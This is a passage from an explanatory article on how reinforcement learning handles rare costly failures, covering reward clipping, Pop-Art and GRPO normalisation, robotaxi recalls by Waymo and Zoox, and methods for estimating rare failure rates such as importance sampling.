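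Liu and Feng point out that the problem gets worse as driving improves, because a safer car has fewer dangerous moments to learn from. A robot that has cut its use of the shortcut to 1% of runs has an accident in about one of every 1,560 batches of 64 runs. Between accidents, every quick delivery on the shortcut pushes the robot back towards the mistake of using it.

### Clipping the reward

A single large reward can also produce a step big enough to ruin what a network has already learned. The deep Q-network (DQN), a system from 2015 that learned many Atari games with one set of training settings, avoided this by clipping every reward to the range from −1 to +1. For the robot, a quick delivery would still count as +1, but an accident would count as −1, and the shortcut's value would become

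$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times (-1) = +0.998.$$

The shortcut now looks almost as good as it would if accidents never happened, and it would still look worthwhile until half of all runs ended in an accident.

Clipping makes an agent pursue frequent rewards instead of a high total, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, far more than a pellet, but a clipped agent gets +1 for either, so it has no greater incentive to eat ghosts. In Time Pilot, however, the clipped agent shoots at anything that moves and scores higher than an agent that receives the true rewards and pursues the valuable mothership. Clipping can be a good heuristic when frequent small rewards are the safer route to a high score, but for the robot, those rewards make the shortcut look safe.

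DQN also clipped the errors it learned from, which are the differences between its predictions and their target values. This alone would mislead the robot. Even if an accident scores its full −5,000, it can lower the estimate no more than an error of 1 would, so the estimate settles at about +0.999, where the upward and downward pulls balance.

A gentler approach compresses large numbers without cutting them off. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) gives the formula

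$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\big(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1\big),$$

which turns +1 into about 0.41 and −5,000 into about −69.7. Averaging the robot's transformed payoffs gives +0.34, which is still the wrong sign. The accident would have to cost about 172,000 before the average turned negative, compared with 999 for the true payoffs.

### When one network covers many situations

Large rewards can distort many of a network's predictions because the network uses the same parameters in many situations. Correcting the prediction for one situation also changes the predictions for similar ones. This sharing lets the network generalise, but it can also make the network treat a rare exception like the common cases it resembles.

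A small calculation shows how. Suppose accidents happen only on ice, in every thousandth run, and that the robot can see the ice. Let an accident cost 500, so that the shortcut is worth +0.499 on average. The robot should take the shortcut when it's dry and the normal route when it's icy. Its network predicts the value of the shortcut as

$$v = b + wx,$$

where $x$ is 0 on a dry day and only 0.1 on an icy one, because the two scenes look much alike to the network. After each run, training compares the payoff with $v$ to get an error $e$, then adds $\alpha e$ to $b$ and $\alpha e x$ to $w$. The step size $\alpha$ determines how fast it learns. Assume that the network starts by valuing every run at +1 and keeps receiving results from the shortcut.

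With a step size of 0.1, the prediction for ice turns negative after two accidents. But each accident also lowers $b$ by about 50, so for nearly 40 runs afterwards the robot wrongly avoids the shortcut on dry days. With a step size of 0.001, the dry prediction stays positive, but the prediction for ice turns negative only after about 140 accidents, or 140,000 runs, and the robot takes the shortcut on ice until then. If the network distinguished ice more sharply, with $x = 1$, two accidents would be enough even at the smaller step size.

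Van Hasselt and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a small but real network. They gave it whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 in binary and trained it to output the same numbers. After every 1,000 samples, they presented 65,535, whose binary form is sixteen ones. They tried a wide range of step sizes, repeated the test 50 times and compared the errors over 5,000 samples. Ordinary training did best with a step size of about 0.0003, small enough that the huge targets did not disrupt the network's training. With steps that small, the network hardly improved on the ordinary numbers between the huge targets.

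The experiment measures the errors on ordinary and rare targets together, so it doesn't show how long a rare exception stays unlearned. It does show that a rare large target can force a network to learn everything else slowly. The rare input was also easy to recognise. The accident in the original shortcut example is a harder case, because it happens at random and nothing the robot sees beforehand predicts it.

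### Rescaling without changing the average

Van Hasselt and colleagues developed Pop-Art to make clipping unnecessary. The method keeps a running mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of the target values, and trains the network on $(Y-m)/s$ instead of on each target $Y$. To make a prediction, it reverses the scaling:

$$v = s\,(Wh + b) + m,$$

where $h$ is the output of the network's inner layers, and $W$ and $b$ are the parameters of the last layer. Whenever $m$ and $s$ change, Pop-Art adjusts the last layer to compensate:

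$$W_{\text{new}} = \frac{s}{s_{\text{new}}}\,W, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{s\,b + m - m_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{new}}}.$$

This adjustment leaves every prediction unchanged. Without it, one large target would change the scale and therefore every other prediction.

Unlike clipping, this scaling is reversible, so the correct value of the shortcut is still −4.001. It also limits the effect of a single target. If each new target has weight $\beta$ in the running statistics, no scaled target can exceed $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$ in magnitude, which is about 100 when $\beta$ is 0.0001. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that Pop-Art is equivalent to ordinary training with smaller updates to the inner layers. The last layer still moves in proportion to the full error, which preserves the size of a rare loss.

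In the test with binary numbers, Pop-Art made much smaller errors than ordinary training and could use a step size ten times as large. A version that rescaled the targets without preserving the predictions also learned faster than ordinary training, but its errors on the ordinary numbers rose after each large target.

The researchers then replaced clipping with Pop-Art in an agent that played 57 Atari games. The new agent did at least as well as the agent trained with clipping on 32 of them, and in Ms. Pac-Man it learned to hunt ghosts. The median improvement was only 0.4%, with large gains in some games and large losses in others. Pop-Art's main benefit was that the agent could learn from the true scores without a drop in overall performance.

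*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested agents on Catch, a simple game, with all rewards multiplied by 1,000. A standard agent scored 0.002, and the same agent with Pop-Art scored 0.996. When rewards were a thousand times smaller than normal, neither version learned to play. Pop-Art helped with large rewards, but every reward in that test was large, so the result is little evidence of how it handles rare ones.

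### Grading attempts against their group

Developers who train language models to reason often use a different kind of rescaling. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model answers each prompt several times. These attempts, called rollouts, form a group of size $G$. Each rollout with reward $R_i$ gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

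Suppose one rollout scores $D$ points below all the others, which are equal. It then lies $D(G-1)/G$ below the mean, and the standard deviation is $D\sqrt{G-1}/G$. Its advantage is therefore

$$-\frac{D(G-1)/G}{D\sqrt{G-1}/G} = -\sqrt{G-1}.$$

$D$ cancels out, so in a group of eight, the worst rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 whether it lost 5 points or 5 million. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage in a group of $G$ can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, only the sign of the reward difference remains. If one of the two runs takes the shortcut and the other takes the normal route, the shortcut's average advantage is +0.998, exactly the same as under clipping.

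The table shows the shortcut's average advantage in groups of eight where four runs take the shortcut and four take the normal route. The figures are calculated from the formula, not taken from a published experiment.

| Group | Share of groups | Mean subtracted, no division | Mean subtracted, then divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 99.6% | +0.5 | +1 |
| One accident | 0.4% | −624.6 | −0.38 |
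| Average over all groups | 100% | −2.0 | +0.99 |

Training favours the shortcut when each group's payoffs are divided by their standard deviation. Without that division, the average has the right sign, and its value is half of −4.001 because the shortcut's own payoffs make up half of each group. Dividing every group by the same fixed number would do no harm. But the standard deviation is 0.5 in a group without an accident and about 1,654 in a group with one, so the groups that contain the evidence against the shortcut get less than 1/3,000 of the weight of the others.

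In this setting, training favours the shortcut until the accident's probability reaches about 1 in 4, although the correct threshold is 1 in 5,001. A large enough group solves the problem because it nearly always contains an accident, but when the accident's probability is 1 in 1,000, this takes roughly 8,000 runs per group. Developers conventionally use 8 or 16, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026).

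Another problem appears once the robot prefers the shortcut. If all eight runs in a group take it, their advantages add up to zero, so the group doesn't make the robot more or less likely to take the shortcut. This is true even if one run ends in an accident, and dropping the division doesn't change it. If the robot takes the shortcut 99% of the time, all eight runs take it in 92% of groups.

### What happens without the division

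In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed the division for a different reason and called the result Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). They noticed that the division gives extra weight to questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because the rewards in those groups vary little. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group mean only rescales an unbiased estimate by a constant, so the change in what training maximises comes from the division.

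Their analysis covers rewards of 0 or 1, where the division can help rare failures. If one answer in eight is wrong, subtracting the mean gives it an advantage of −0.875, and the division enlarges this to −2.65. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) observes that as a model improves, its remaining failures get increasingly large negative advantages. These rewards treat every failure as equally bad, so no information about severity can be lost. The robot's problem arises because one failure is thousands of times worse than an ordinary result.

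The closest experimental evidence comes from models that predict probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) rewarded models with the logarithm of the probability they had assigned to the actual outcome. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time, and a group of four rollouts predicts 85%, 90%, 95% and 99%. When the event happens, all four get similar rewards. When it doesn't, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 18 times as large. If advantages aren't divided by this standard deviation, the correct prediction of 90% has the highest average advantage and 99% has the lowest. Dividing by it gives 99% the highest average advantage, because it shrinks the heavy penalty for being confidently wrong.

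Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a simulation with known probabilities, where GRPO pushed predictions to the lowest or highest value available. The average calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. When they trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The share of correct yes-or-no answers barely changed in either case, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

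Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extend the analysis to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. With very large groups, training aims for distorted probabilities

$$\tilde{q}(k) \propto \frac{q(k)}{s_k + \epsilon},$$

where $q(k)$ is the correct probability of outcome $k$, $s_k$ is the spread of the rewards when $k$ happens, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the rewards vary ten times as much after a 1% outcome as after the alternative, the model learns to give that outcome about 0.1%. The distortion can also go the other way, depending on the spreads. When Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast news events, the division made its probabilities too extreme, again with little effect on how often its top choice was right.

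Removing the division also has drawbacks. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), it improved both quality and variety when the rewards came from a learned reward model, but made little difference in mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. In *GDPO* (2026), a small model had to call software tools correctly and in the right format. After normal GRPO training, 76% of its answers had the correct format, but none did when it was trained without the division. That model was learning from two rewards at once, so the result may not carry over to the robot. Removing the division would also make the robot's training less stable, because the accident's advantage in a group with one accident would be about −4,375, compared with ±0.5 for runs in a group without one.

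*MC-GRPO* (2026) subtracts the median reward instead of the mean and divides by the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) instead of the standard deviation. This is meant to make training less sensitive to occasional outliers in small groups. A single extreme loss hardly changes the median or the deviation, so its advantage keeps growing in magnitude with the size of the loss, as long as the other rewards differ enough. This would preserve the severity of the accident, but it would also bring back the very large updates that normalisation usually prevents.

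## What deployed agents do in rare situations

Deployed agents meet situations that their training data hardly covered. Driverless cars have left the best record of what agents do in these situations, because American regulators require their operators to report crashes and software recalls. The companies write their own recall reports, and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes them. Most of the record concerns Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs nearly 4,000 robotaxis in 15 metropolitan areas.

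Some of the cars failed by carrying on as if nothing were unusual, much like the robot that keeps taking its shortcut. Others failed by stopping in places where it was dangerous to stop.

### Carrying on as normal

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first. It then steered around the bus's front corner, crossed in front of the bus close to students getting off, and drove away along its left side.

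Waymo explained this behaviour that December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. Getting out of a bus's way is nearly always right, and the feature had caused no such trouble before. But a release from August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as an obstruction and drove on to clear the way.

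Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. On 12 January 2026, another of its cars passed a school bus in Austin, for a different reason. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, the car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

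Austin's school district documented 19 violations and, according to The Robot Report, asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses loaded and unloaded. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software fix had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

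The flood recall began with one incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The Next Web (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. It seems to have followed the ordinary rule of slowing down for a hazard in the lane. That is sensible for a puddle, but a car can lose control in deep water even if it enters slowly.

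Waymo had no software fix ready, so the same day it used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar failure with smoke. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty cars came to a fire in Las Vegas (location from The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*). Heavy smoke hid the scene, and the fire crew had not yet put out traffic cones. The car drove into the smoke, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed out with help from a remote operator, and the crew then closed two of the three lanes with cones. Zoox recalled the software in all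 105 of its cars and wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that it had never had another event of this kind. The car seems to have treated a lane without cones or solid obstacles as open.

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a freeway lane and entered an active construction zone. A month earlier, six others in Phoenix had driven past ramp-closure signs at freeway entrances. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the May events to the software "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Cars with identical software can repeat the same mistake across a whole fleet, whereas human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent.

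Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway rides. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another construction closure, on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities too (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

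### Stopping in the wrong place

When a driverless car can't continue, it usually stops, and in most places this is the safest thing to do. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an investigation by the online newsletter Understanding AI, describes a case where stopping was dangerous. On a rainy day in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles got around it. A fifth, an SUV, hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 4.5 metres onto the road below. Two of the truck's passengers complained of back pain.

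In March 2026, according to a passenger's post on Reddit, a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its service area because of roadworks and braked diagonally across a highway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes, until a tow truck came. Many cars can also stop at once, which can hold up traffic in much of a city. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

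Two accidents involving people trapped under cars show why engineers can't solve this with a fixed rule to stop or to move. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver struck a woman and threw her in front of a car belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. The car seems to have been clearing the lane, which is usually good practice after a minor collision.

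In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a Waymo while it was moving. The car braked but ran over his right foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until rescuers lifted the car off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers had probably studied the Cruise accident and may have made their cars less likely to move after a crash. Staying still kept the teenager trapped, though it would have prevented the Cruise car from dragging the woman in San Francisco.

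Waymo's cars failed in two ways in San Francisco on the evening of 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for a fireworks show. As the crowd left, the cars blocked intersections, and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours. At least two of the cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, which summarises a New York Times report, quotes a passenger whose car smelled of burning and then stalled at the next intersection. The cars may have treated the fireworks as harmless litter and the crowd as an obstacle to wait for, but this is a guess, because passengers and reporters could not see what the software had detected.

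### Which part of the system failed

The public files seldom show whether these cars had learned to give rare events too little weight. A driverless car has to perceive the scene, predict what other road users will do and choose an action. Engineers may have trained some of these steps and written others by hand. NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo and Zoox left it blank in all four of their reports, which covered school buses, floods, construction zones and smoke.

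The car in San Antonio had detected the water, so at least part of the fault lay in how it responded. An agent that gave too little weight to a small chance of deep water would slow down and drive on, but so would a car with a hand-written rule to slow down for any water. In the smoke case, Zoox states only that its software may fail to "detect and respond", so it is unclear whether the car detected the smoke. Waymo's remedy for construction zones improved both how its cars recognize the zones and how they prioritize them over other hazards.

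Waymo's school-bus report is the most explicit. A change in prediction triggered the illegal passes, but Waymo responded by changing a priority, so that staying still for a school bus now comes before clearing the way for other vehicles. This suggests that the old priority was already wrong and that the earlier predictions had kept it from causing harm. Waymo doesn't say whether engineers wrote that priority or a network learned it.

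Counting incidents by their visible result would hide these differences. The Austin car, which stopped and asked for help but got the wrong answer from a person, would count the same as the Atlanta car, which drove off on its own. None of these files identifies a faulty reward model or distorted policy training as the cause, so none is direct evidence that either causes accidents on the road.

### Which mistakes end in crashes

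Understanding AI reviewed all 78 driverless-car crashes that Waymo reported between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Another vehicle or a bicycle hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
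| Nothing hit the Waymo, but its presence or position may have mattered | 2 |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |

Other drivers made most of the serious mistakes. When a Waymo may have contributed, it had nearly always been too cautious, as in the fall from US 101 and the trapped foot. In Palo Alto, a cyclist crossing against a red light ran into a Waymo that had stopped inside the crosswalk to let him pass. In Phoenix, another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo that had braked for a dog. The company also described a stop for a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed.

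The main exception was in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child near a Santa Monica elementary school at drop-off time. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact. The car was within the 25 mph limit, but a 15 mph zone was only 40 feet away, and a careful driver might have gone more slowly with so many children nearby. According to the NTSB, the child had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

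The review is good evidence about what causes serious crashes, though it relies on Waymo's own descriptions. It is weak evidence that driverless cars are too cautious in general. Any driver behind a car that stops on a freeway could hit it, but illegally passing a school bus usually causes no collision. Waymo's school-bus violations happened in the same months as the review, but none is among the 78 because none caused a collision.

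The lack of collisions also doesn't show that the illegal passes were safe. School districts in Austin and Atlanta documented 25 in total. If each had carried the same 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident as the delivery robot's shortcut, there would still have been a 98% chance of no accidents.

### The average record

By the usual measures, Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers. The company estimates that through the end of 2025 they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same cities, 83% fewer that set off an airbag, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. Waymo counts all crashes, regardless of fault.

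*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an independent study of crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers first removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, which left 736 crashes. Companies report scrapes that ordinary drivers never would, so the researchers then kept only the 22% they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymos without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

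Waymo's advantage varied from 76% in Phoenix to only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. *Rise of the machines* could calculate rates only for Waymo because the other companies don't disclose their driverless mileage. Rear-end collisions dominate the later review, but this study found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often per mile than into human-driven cars, which makes it unlikely that erratic braking was a major cause, at least up to 2024.

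These figures don't cover everything that the recalls concern. The institute's data end before Waymo began its freeway service in 2025. Streetsblog USA's opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) points out that crash statistics also leave out harm that happens without a collision. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and the patient dies, the death isn't counted as a crash. A крash rate per mile also doesn't show how many accidents happen in total. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate is falling, but that accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road.

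### Are these edge cases?

The industry calls a situation an "edge case" when it is so unusual that nobody prepared the car for it. NHTSA (2026) found a pattern of driverless cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote, "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases,'" and called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency".

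He asked developers to put their resources into fixing the problem and announced meetings with them by the end of the month. The agency is also drafting national performance standards, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. A human driver who obstructs an emergency crew can face a fine or jail, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) notes that it isn't clear how the agency would punish a company.

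Part of the disagreement comes from measuring rarity in different ways. Suppose a certain kind of emergency scene comes up once in a million miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet one in a century. Waymo's fleet, which was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, would meet about a hundred a year at that rate. The scene is just as rare per mile for the fleet, and may be just as rare in the training data, but the company can't treat it as unforeseeable. After the incident in Atlanta, NHTSA inferred from the miles driven that similar incidents had probably happened before.

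Developers can reply that a low probability still makes a problem less serious. In 2025 Zoox told NHTSA that two software problems were not safety defects because the situations that caused them were unlikely and the consequences minor. It nevertheless filed a recall, citing the agency's position and the value of transparency (Zoox, 2025). Zoox was right to consider both probability and severity, since expected harm depends on both. But its argument doesn't excuse a car that blocks an ambulance, because the consequences can be fatal even though the situation may be unlikely.

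Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, argues in a statement reported by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video. That standard is fair for deciding whether replacing human drivers with Waymos would reduce crashes, and the data suggest it would. But a car can be safer than a human driver on average and still be dangerous in a construction zone, so the average doesn't settle whether Waymo should leave a known fault in place. California's DMV requires evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before freeway service returns.

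## Estimating how often rare failures occur

The rarer a driverless car's failures have to be, the more evidence a regulator needs before it can trust the car. A developer can repeat a situation and count the failures, but confirming a very low rate this way takes millions of attempts. Other methods need far fewer attempts because they rely on assumptions about where failures happen or how their probability decreases.

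### Counting clean runs

Suppose a developer tests the robot's shortcut $n$ times and sees no accident. The highest accident probability $p$ that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: no failures in $n$ runs gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. Three thousand clean runs put the bound at 1 in 1,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in a million, the developer needs about 3 million clean runs.

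The shortcut is worth taking if fewer than 1 run in 5,001 ends in an accident, and showing this takes about 15,000 runs without an accident. Many routes worth taking would fail this test. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the shortcut would gain half a point per run, yet 78% of 15,000-run tests would include an accident. The developer could continue after one accident, but would then need about 24,000 runs in all.

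Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the company would need to drive 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that its accident rate is below one per 100 million miles. That would take almost three years at Waymo's October 2025 pace of two million miles a week. The result would strictly apply only to the software that drove those miles, and a single new release caused the school-bus violations.

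Measuring a failure rate takes even longer than bounding it. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of runs needed to estimate a failure probability $\mu$ with a relative error of $\epsilon$ as

$$N > \frac{1-\mu}{\mu\,\epsilon^2}.$$

Estimating the probability of the robot's accident with an error of 10% requires about 100,000 runs. For a failure with a probability of one in a billion, the same error requires about 100 billion runs.

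### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets a developer make accidents happen as often as they like in a simulator and correct for it afterwards. The developer draws each outcome from an artificial distribution, called the proposal, which might make half of all runs on the shortcut end in an accident. The developer then multiplies each outcome's payoff by a weight, which is the outcome's true probability divided by its probability under the proposal.

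| Outcome | True probability | Proposal | Weight | Weighted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick delivery | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | +1.998 |
| Accident | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | −10 |

The weighted payoffs average −4.001, the correct value of the shortcut. The variance per draw falls from about 25,000 for the original payoffs to about 36, so 36 draws give as precise an estimate as 25,000 ordinary runs. A proposal that draws the accident 83% of the time would reduce the variance further, to 20.

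The example is artificial because anyone who can fill in the table already knows the answer. In practice, testers may know how often ice forms or other drivers cut in, but not whether the agent will cope. They run the agent in these conditions more often than the conditions naturally occur, then weight the results to correct for the difference.

Importance sampling can go wrong if the proposal leaves out a cause of failure. Suppose half of the robot's accidents come from ice and half from falling branches, but the developer knows only about ice. Half of the simulated runs are accidents on ice, and the rest contain everything else in its natural proportions. A branch then causes an accident in about 1 simulated run in 4,000, so 78% of tests with 1,000 runs contain no branch accidents. In those tests, the estimated value of the shortcut is about −1.5, with an apparent standard error of only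 0.1. The true variance is about 25,000, which is no better than without importance sampling, but this can't be seen from the results.

Keeping some natural runs in the mixture at least limits the damage, because no weight here exceeds 2. Corso and colleagues call this defensive importance sampling.

When runs are long, a few with very large weights can also dominate the estimate. If the proposal changes the probabilities at every step, a run's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. If each step raises the average squared weight by 10%, 100 steps raise it almost 14,000-fold.

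### Learning where an agent fails

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used an agent's training to find a good proposal distribution. An agent fails often early in training, and the researchers assumed that these failures happen in much the same situations as the finished agent's. They trained a network on records from early training to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions.

They tried this on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated human body, which failed if it fell over. To search for a failure, they drew many random starts, tested the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling with a weaker preference for risky starts. If one start was 100 times as likely as another to end in failure, it got ten times as many tests, relative to how often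 each occurred naturally.

| Tests needed | Car, random starts | Car, with predictor | Body, random starts | Body, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The median speed-up over five agents in searching for a failure was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the body. The speed-ups for estimating the failure rate were only 14-fold and 34-fold. A search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate has to cover all the ways the agent fails.

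The simulated body had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes. A developer who then tested it with random starts for the same number of episodes would have had a 5% to 10% chance of seeing no failures, and most developers test for much less time than they train. The team also compared 50 versions of the agent. With random starts, 36 of them never failed, so these tests could not rank those 36.

The method's weak point is its assumption that failures early and late in training are alike. A simpler search, which retested only the starting conditions that had led to failures in training, found no failures for one of the agents, even though that agent still failed from other starting conditions. Training can evidently remove the failures an agent has already met and leave others. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates by running millions of random tests, but the developer of a physical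 robot can't run that many.

The method also wouldn't help with the delivery robot's accident, which is equally likely however the run begins. The tester would have to control the random events during the run. Corso and colleagues do this by training a second policy that chooses disturbances step by step, but they demonstrated it only on a controller that balances a pendulum.

### Dangerous traffic on demand

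Traffic is much harder to control than a pendulum because many cars make many decisions, and changing all those decisions would make the weights useless. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by changing only a few. The simulated cars drive as recorded human drivers do, except that at selected moments one of them may make a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the car under test. At every other moment the ratio is exactly 1, so the weights stay manageable.

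A neural network learns how likely the dangerous move should be at each step, and its reward is higher when the estimated crash rate varies less. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the related task of causing as many crashes as possible, because almost all the training data came from uneventful driving. Dense reinforcement learning addresses this by removing every step without a realistic chance of a crash and joining up the rest. This discarded 99.3% of the steps, and the network then learned the task.

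In the basic test, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests with ordinary simulated traffic and about 91,000 with the trained traffic, or 2,100 times fewer. Crashes happened in about 1 test in 300 with the trained traffic, compared with 1 in 6 million with ordinary traffic. After weighting, their types and severities matched those in ordinary traffic.

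The researchers also put a real car on two test tracks in Michigan and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in ordinary traffic. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* reports a 99.99% reduction in test miles, which corresponds to a 10,000-fold speed-up, between the simulated and the track results.

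These estimates are only as accurate as the model of ordinary traffic used to calculate the weights. Feng and colleagues modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not weather, signs or temporary changes to the road. Their test therefore did not cover floods, smoke or construction cones, which caused three of the recalls by Waymo and Zoox.

Later simulators are designed to cover a wider range of dangers more realistically. *TeraSim* (2025) combines a model of natural traffic with one that makes rare dangers more frequent, and uses them to estimate crash rates and look for dangers nobody had listed in advance. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticizes rare-event simulation for relying on simplified probability models. It instead searches through the complete paths of several vehicles, penalizing paths that depart too far from normal driving. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario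 Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) retrieves real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers, so that they cause danger in the ways people do.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Importance sampling needs failures that a tester can produce. Extreme value theory estimates the chance of failures nobody has observed by extrapolating from the most extreme observations available, but it needs a continuous measure of how close each run came to failure.

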